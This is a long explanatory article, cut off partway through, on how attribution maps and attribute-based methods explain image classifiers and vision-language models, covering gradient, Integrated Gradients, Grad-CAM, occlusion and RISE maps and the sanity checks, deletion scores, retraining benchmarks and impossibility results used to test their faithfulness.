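# Attribution Maps over Named and Discovered Visual Attributes: How They Explain What a Vision Model Responds To

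## What does an attribution map show?

An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, is a heatmap that scores each region of an image by its influence on a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. People usually compute a map because the classifier gives a label without explaining it. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from such a model, or an engineer who wants to know why it labelled a sheep as a cow, can use the map to find the part of the image that influenced the result.

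Attribute-based methods try to establish what the model responded to in a region as well as where the region lies. An attribute, which most papers call a "concept", is a visual property that a person could recognise, such as a texture, a colour, an object part or a caption printed in the corner of a photograph. These methods take many of their techniques from attribution maps and so share some of their weaknesses.

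### From pixels to logits

Many experiments in this field use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). A colour photograph at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, which the classifier turns into 1,000 scores, one for each class.

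A convolutional network does this with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. The next layer applies its own filters to those channels, and so on. Through the network, the grid becomes coarser and the number of channels grows. In VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network used in many of the early experiments, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels.

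A layer's activations are the numbers it produces. The 512 numbers in one cell of VGG-16's last grid are the activation of one patch, here a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Pixels well outside the square also affect these numbers, because the filters of earlier layers overlap.

The network computes a logit $S_c$, or raw score, for each class $c$ from the last grid. ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network, averages each channel over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with different weights for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes.

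A vision transformer instead divides the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels each, which gives 196 patches for a standard input. It turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others. The model computes the logits from the average of the final lists, or from an additional list that gathers information from all the patches. Here, too, every patch has an activation at every layer, but by the later layers that activation may carry information from anywhere in the image.

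An attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of contributions, one for each input feature, relative to a baseline input. The paper argues that blaming a cause always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Images have no obvious way to represent the absence of a feature, and the methods below differ mainly in how they represent it.

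### The plain gradient

The oldest of the four methods makes only an infinitesimal change to the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model. If the score of class $c$ were simply $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

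$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel has three colour values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's value in the map. This takes very little computation because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits, and most later methods do the same. One reason to prefer them, which Simonyan and colleagues pointed out when synthesising images that maximise a class score, is that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Another is that the gradients of probabilities shrink towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*).

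A bright pixel in a gradient map means that a small change to that pixel would change the logit a lot, not that the pixel's current value raised the logit. Because the map shows absolute values, it also does not show whether increasing the pixel's value would raise or lower the logit. Grabska-Barwińska uses "saliency map" for unsigned maps and "attribution map" for signed ones, a useful distinction that most authors do not make. A simple way to get a signed map is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. She did this for a linear handwritten-digit classifier with no constant terms, so the products add up exactly to the class score. Nearly all the pixels of a handwritten 3 counted in favour of the class "3", while most pixels of a 6 counted against the class "1".

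This works less well for deep networks, partly because their output can be flat around a given input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops changing once $x$ reaches 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to $x$, the only input. Something similar can happen when a photograph contains so much evidence for a class that slightly more or less of it leaves the output unchanged.

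### Integrated Gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is to add up gradients along a whole path instead of taking one at the end of it. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and brightens it step by step into the actual image $x$. For input number $i$ and model output $F$ the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

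In the one-variable network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise developers to check the total each time.

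The maps keep both positive and negative values, and the sign can be informative. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, the attribution was concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the rim and negative values inside. Sundararajan and colleagues inferred that the network relied on the lesion's boundary.

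The choice of baseline strongly affects the map, as Grabska-Barwińska notes. A black image is meant to represent the absence of any object, and the network's score for it is close to zero. But the formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that is black in the photograph receives no attribution, even if it belongs to the object, such as a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an image of random noise would also represent the absence of an object and would produce a different map.

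The case for the method is mathematical. Its developers looked for an experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model and found none, so they listed properties that any attribution should have and looked for a method that satisfied them all. One property is completeness, and another is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Many paths from baseline to input satisfy these requirements, but only the straight one also treats interchangeable inputs alike.

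Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the uniqueness claim. They supply four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Even a sound proof leaves open which method to prefer. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3) has an output of 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. A rule from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

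### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works instead on the grid of a late convolutional layer, where the channels respond to larger structures such as object parts. For each channel $k$ it averages the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and uses this average as the channel's weight. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, clipped at zero:

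$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a small network's last layer has two channels on a grid of 2 by 2 cells. Channel A has the value 4 at top left, channel B has the value 2 at bottom right, and all other values are zero. The network averages each channel, which gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and multiplies the averages by class weights of +2 and −1. The logit is the sum, 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

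Each cell contributes one quarter of its value to its channel's average, so raising any cell of A by 1 raises the logit by 0.5, and raising any cell of B by 1 lowers it by 0.25. These changes, 0.5 and −0.25, are the two channel weights.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
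| After clipping at zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before clipping, the cells add up to 1.5, which is the logit. After clipping, the bottom right cell, which held evidence against the class, looks the same as the two empty cells, so a reader of the heatmap can't tell whether it was irrelevant or counted against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues clip because cells with negative values probably belong to other objects, and because maps without clipping were worse at locating the object of the class. These reasons are weaker when the aim is to explain the score rather than to find the cat. To recover the evidence that clipping removes, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the small network, this gives weights of −0.5 and 0.25, and the clipped map has a single bright cell at bottom right, with a value of 0.5.

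The map's cells add up to the logit, apart from a constant added to each logit, when only averaging and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, as in ResNet-50. VGG-16 has further non-linear layers after the grid, so its channel weights are only a linear approximation and the cells need not add up to the logit. In either case the map is as coarse as the grid, which is 14 by 14 for VGG-16, and the smooth colours in published figures come from enlarging it.

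### Occlusion and random masking

A gradient estimates how a small change to the input would affect the output. We can also make a large change and measure its effect. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If the class score drops when a region is hidden, that region mattered to the score, and the map shows the size of the drop at each position.

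A fixed square suits some objects better than others. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced it with thousands of random masks. RISE draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, sets each to 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random distance. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the cells set to 0, and runs the model. The map is an average of all the masks, weighted by the scores that the masked images obtained:

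$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_i$ is one of the $N$ masks, $I \odot M_i$ is the masked image and $f$ is the model's score. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires one run of the model, but the method needs no access to the network's internals. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes this as the method's primary advantage.

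If we ignore the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's RISE value is the mean score over all masks that leave it visible (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). This makes RISE values easy to misread. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 whenever region A is visible and 0 otherwise. Region A then receives 0.8. Region B has no influence on the score, but it receives 0.4 because A is also visible in half of the masks that show B. Only the differences between regions are meaningful, and the zero point of the colour scale is a presentation choice.

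Both methods share a more serious problem, because covering part of an image also adds something to it. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that a grey pixel in a photograph represents the colour grey, not "no information". The altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, and classifiers often lose confidence on such images for that reason alone. In their example, the network VGG-19 labelled a photograph of a bird as a ptarmigan with probability 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so an occlusion map would have ranked the background above the bird. Yi and colleagues instead fill the gap with plausible pixels from a generative model, and replacing the background this way made no notable difference.

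The four methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their maps to match. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions in the same order. They presented this as a success because the older methods they compared scored even lower, but it is still weak agreement between two explanations of the same network. Researchers have since devised tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned.

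### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly accurate attribution map is just a set of locations with numbers attached. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with "Man on the Moon", a photograph of an astronaut standing on the lunar surface. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified it as a shovel, though there is no shovel in the picture. A heatmap marks the regions that supported the label, but those regions show parts of an astronaut and some ground, which doesn't explain the error.

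The researchers' own method splits the explanation by attribute. An algorithm finds the attributes in the network's activations, and the two that most influenced this prediction look like dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in ImageNet's shovel photographs, and so are people in ski pants clearing snow from a driveway. A spacesuit's trousers resemble ski pants, and the network's training data probably included no astronaut's trousers. These attributes make the mistake understandable. They also suggest that the network will tend to label other people in padded trousers on bare ground as "shovel", which could be tested. The names "dirt" and "ski pants" are the researchers' interpretation of what the algorithm found, so the explanation depends on how accurate those names are.

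The reader of an ordinary heatmap has to infer which attribute the model responded to. For example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep, and a RISE map located the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep were scarce in the training data. They may well be right, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to the animal's outline or posture.

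Knowing where a model responds is sometimes nearly enough to tell what it responds to. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers suspected that the network was using gender. They then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps only highlighted the head. People who already knew of the stereotype inferred that the network was using gender, and the count and the retraining made that inference credible. Fel (2024), in the doctoral thesis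 *Sparks of Explainability*, reports the same pattern from user studies, in which heatmaps were enough to expose simple biases but helped little in complex cases.

### Attributes and the scope of an explanation

An explanation can use named or discovered attributes. People choose named attributes before the analysis and define them by labels, example images or text. For example, someone who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes can collect photographs of striped things, find out how stripes affect the network's activations, and test whether the logit for "zebra" depends on them. This answers a specific question, but only about attributes that somebody thought of. Fel and colleagues object that it requires prior knowledge of what might matter and a labelled set of images for each attribute.

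A discovered attribute is a direction or cluster that an algorithm finds in the model's activations and people then interpret. For the ImageNet class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found six attributes, which they interpreted as the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Few people would have thought to test for jeans. An attribute that makes sense to people is not necessarily one the model uses to classify, so its importance has to be measured separately.

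Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for example that the trousers and the ground in a particular photograph led to "shovel". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset, for example a ranking of the six chain-saw attributes by their influence on the chain-saw prediction across many photographs. All the maps described above are local. Collecting maps of many photographs does not by itself give a global explanation, because a position in one photograph does not correspond to the same position in another. Attributes can recur across photographs, so measurements of "jeans" in two photographs are comparable, provided that the same direction in the activations stands for jeans in both.

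## Does a heatmap depend on what the model has learned?

An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph. It uses no training data or classifier, so its output cannot explain a prediction. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this output looks strikingly similar to the maps of some attribution methods. A map that highlights the outline of a bird therefore doesn't show that the classifier has found the bird, because the same outline might appear for a network that has learned nothing.

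Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. Nobody has a correct map to compare with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They alter the model or the image and check whether the map or the model's output changes as it should.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the random-weights test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the image. At each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers and kept the rest intact, with similar results.

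In the random-labels test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps still resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, they don't depend on the relation between images and labels.

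The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. This gives crisp, attractive maps, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

After several stages of randomisation, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the bird, but its signs were unrelated to the original ones. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradients by $x_i - x'_i$, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. The product therefore keeps the outline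 even if the gradients are noise, and anyone who looks only at brightness could mistake the map of a randomised network for a real explanation.

Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM scored about as high as the two methods that failed on structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures. Adebayo and colleagues still passed it because its maps were sensitive to the randomisation.

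An untrained network can produce an outline because its architecture is enough to make edges visible, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. The gradient is constant across a uniform region, where the same ones are active everywhere, and changes at an edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there.

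Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the random-weights test doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task. Because a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, a faithful map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may do so too. The similarity between the two maps is then no evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

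They therefore built tasks in which the correct map would differ from an outline of everything visible. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso but not baboon. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Its Guided Backprop maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference. Guided Backprop therefore passed the test on these tasks, after failing it on the original ones.

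The evidence in this reply is a set of example maps, and it covers only random weights, not random labels. It still refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is insensitive to the model in general. A failure shows that a method could not distinguish a trained network from a random one on a particular task, which remains a good reason not to use it for debugging on similar tasks. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from the dispute that no such test can settle a method's validity independently of the task.

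Passing these tests proves less than failing them. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and output the noise as a heatmap. Its maps would change completely with the weights, so it would pass both tests, but the maps would explain nothing. To find out whether a map marks the right regions, we have to change those regions and run the model again.

### Deletion and insertion

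Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for this purpose, deletion and insertion, along with RISE. Both use only the model's own output. Many earlier evaluations had checked whether the brightest part of a map fell on the object that people had outlined, which penalises a map for showing that a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them.

To compute a deletion score, we rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map. We remove them in that order, a few at a time, and record the model's probability for the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of this probability plotted against the fraction of the image removed. If the pixels ranked first are the ones that matter, the probability falls early and the area is small.

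Suppose we remove the image in thirds, and the model's confidence is 0.9 at the start, then 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0.1. Joining the four points with straight lines gives three strips, each a third wide. The area of a strip is its width times the average of its two heights:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9+0.6}{2}+\frac{0.6+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)=\frac{0.75+0.40+0.15}{3}\approx 0.43$$

A map that ranked the thirds badly might give confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.6. Confidence starts and ends at the same values for both maps and differs only in how soon it falls. The score uses only the order of the pixels, so it doesn't test whether a region that is twice as bright has twice the influence. It also depends on the model's initial confidence, so it is mainly useful for comparing maps of the same image and model.

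Insertion works in the opposite direction. We start with an image that has lost its detail and restore the pixels in order of importance. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Researchers can also delete attributes instead of pixels by changing the model's activations.

As with occlusion, something must replace the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval patch restored to a plain canvas for a balloon, so they began insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but they make the score partly a measure of how the model reacts to grey or blurred patches.

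### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

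Their remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), trains new networks on the damaged images. They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with those ranked most important. At each level, they trained five networks and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

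A small artificial dataset shows the advantage of retraining. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

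On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both combine 15 maps made from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps themselves, did worse than a single map.

The plain gradient passed the randomisation tests but ranked pixels no better than chance. These findings are compatible, because a map can depend on the weights without identifying the pixels that matter most. But ROAR measures something slightly different from faithfulness, since it evaluates a new network. Suppose a bird's head and its wings both identify the species, and the original classifier uses only the head. A faithful map marks the head. After we remove the head, a new network can learn to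 use the wings and lose no accuracy, so the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

Another difficulty is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map traces a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour. A retrained network can learn to recognise this patch, so its accuracy no longer measures how much information the removal destroyed, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the images with pixels removed.

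Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), instead interpolates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise, so that the network can no longer easily detect where the hole was. This works because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and it doesn't transfer to other kinds of data.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a revised version at a 2026 workshop) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry maps. The 2023 version found that blurring a map improves its score, although blurring adds no information about the model. A coarse method such as Grad-CAM may therefore have an advantage over pixel-level methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

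### Seven methods on breast MRI

A recent medical study shows how much such choices matter. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 1,022 single-breast scans and kept 116 for testing. They scored seven explanation methods by deletion and insertion, removing or restoring 5% of the image at a time.

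They compared four methods of removing a patch. Three overwrite it with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The fourth method, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's attention computation instead of replacing it.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random removal and three of the methods; lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients of the class score. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient rather than by the channel's average gradient.

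| | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All three methods appear no better than chance with black patches, but are clearly better than chance with attention masking. The black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were, since even random removal brought average confidence close to one third, which is an even split across the model's three classes. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice and used it for the rest of the study.

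The top-ranked method also depended on the score used. Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead on deletion when only the first 30% of the image counted. The gaps are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so these results are weak evidence for preferring either method.

Whether a map is specific to one class made a larger difference. Some methods, such as those that display raw attention weights, produce one map for all classes, while Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to the 0.512 for random removal and worse than the 0.407 for a map of the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had therefore come from using a map specific to the class being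 measured.

Poolpol and colleagues also say that patch size and the choice to follow the predicted class or the true one can affect a score, but they report no results for either. The study covers one task and one model, whose accuracy was only 0.57. A faithful map should show what even an inaccurate model responds to, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness. However, the methods that scored best on this model may not do so on a stronger one.

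### What completeness leaves open

Part of the case for Integrated Gradients was completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness does not help answer how the output would change if a feature changed a little, which many users want to know.

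A model with a single input $x$ shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function's shape between 0 and 1. All four functions below are small ReLU networks.

| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
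| $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the attribution is 1, a slight increase in $x$ can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the last row the attribution is zero, yet the output is as sensitive to $x$ as in the first row. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly shows how the output responds to a slight increase in $x$ in all four cases.

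The general theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on the averaging rule from economics.

The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood, as a black image does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes ones that combine any local behaviour of interest with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption.

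Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near $x$, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

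A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof follows the same pattern as the table. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both, because the function can change outside the neighbourhood to produce the required total.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, three of which contained small images. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict from the attribution whether the output would go up, and whether it would vary much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted only about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to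 guessing.

The image experiment undermines the common inference that a positive value means more of the feature would raise the score. It is a harsh test, though, because it concerns single pixels and people usually read heatmaps by region. It doesn't show that a bright region as a whole is irrelevant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether a 10-pixel watermark affects a classifier. If the model's output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for one question, but the method guarantees this accuracy.

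### Testing maps for vision-language models

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and generate an answer in words. *AnswerMap* (2026) presents a method for making maps for these models, along with two tests. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own, and asks whether a certain thing, such as a red truck, is present. It then takes the probability of "yes" relative to "no" from the model's output.

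Each cell of the map is the product of its row and column values, so a row value of 0.9 and a column value of 0.8 give 0.72. The whole map takes 16 runs. The method needs only the probabilities of the answer, so it also works for some closed models, and the researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol through its public interface. If an image has trucks in two opposite corners, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty corners, where the trucks' rows and columns cross.

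The agreement test compares the map with the coordinates the model gives when asked to locate the object. The researchers calculate how often the cell containing that point has a higher value on the map than a random cell. Chance is 0.5. The deletion test uses questions that the model answers correctly. The researchers grey out the eight highest-valued cells out of 64, ask the questions again, and count how many answers change.

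The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The agreement scores come from 800 descriptions of objects in photographs. The deletion scores come from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, and GQA, a set about objects and their relations. Gradient relevancy combines attention weights with gradients.

| Map | Agreement | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
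| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53% | 22% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 49% | 18% |
| Gradient relevancy | 0.66 | 37% | 17% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% | 3% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8% | 5% |

A variant that multiplies a 3 by 3 map and a 5 by 5 map reached 0.85 on agreement with the same number of runs. Attention did worse than chance because much of it goes to a few positions unrelated to the question. This is strong evidence against reading raw attention weights as an explanation of these models' answers.

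The advantage over occlusion is less clear. On three other models, including one with 30 billion parameters, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on deletion, although occlusion needs four times as many runs. The agreement test also suits the new method particularly well, since finding the strips that contain a truck and pointing at the truck are nearly the same task. A high score shows that the model locates the truck consistently, but it is weaker evidence of what the model relied on when it answered some other question about the picture.

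Two further controls change the image rather than the model's weights. With a blank image, the map was flat and agreement was exactly 0.5. With a photograph from another example, agreement was 0.475. The map therefore depends on the image and not just on the wording of the question.

Grey patches are a problem here too. The researchers also deleted the entire image for each TextVQA question, to find which answers the model could give without it. Greying out only the region marked by the map changed 22% of those answers, compared with 2% for a random region. The model can't have needed the region for these answers, since it gave them with no image. Some of the changes in a deletion test must therefore come from how the model responds to the damaged picture, so the 53% doesn't measure only how often the model relied on the marked region.

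## How is an attribute named in advance tested in a trained model?

Even a faithful heatmap shows only locations. To check whether a network responds to stripes, we need a definition of stripes to compare with the network's activations. Researchers usually provide one with probe images, which they choose to define an attribute or compute an explanation. These images need not come from the model's training data.

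### Matching single channels to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well each channel of a convolutional network detected named attributes. Its dataset, Broden, merges five labelled image collections and covers 1,197 attributes, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark the attribute pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image.

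For each channel $k$, they collected its values at every position in every image and set a threshold that only 0.5% of the values exceeded. They then enlarged the channel's map to the size of the image $x$ and kept the region $M_k(x)$ above the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labelled with attribute $c$, the match between the two is their intersection divided by their union, with both summed over the dataset:

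$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

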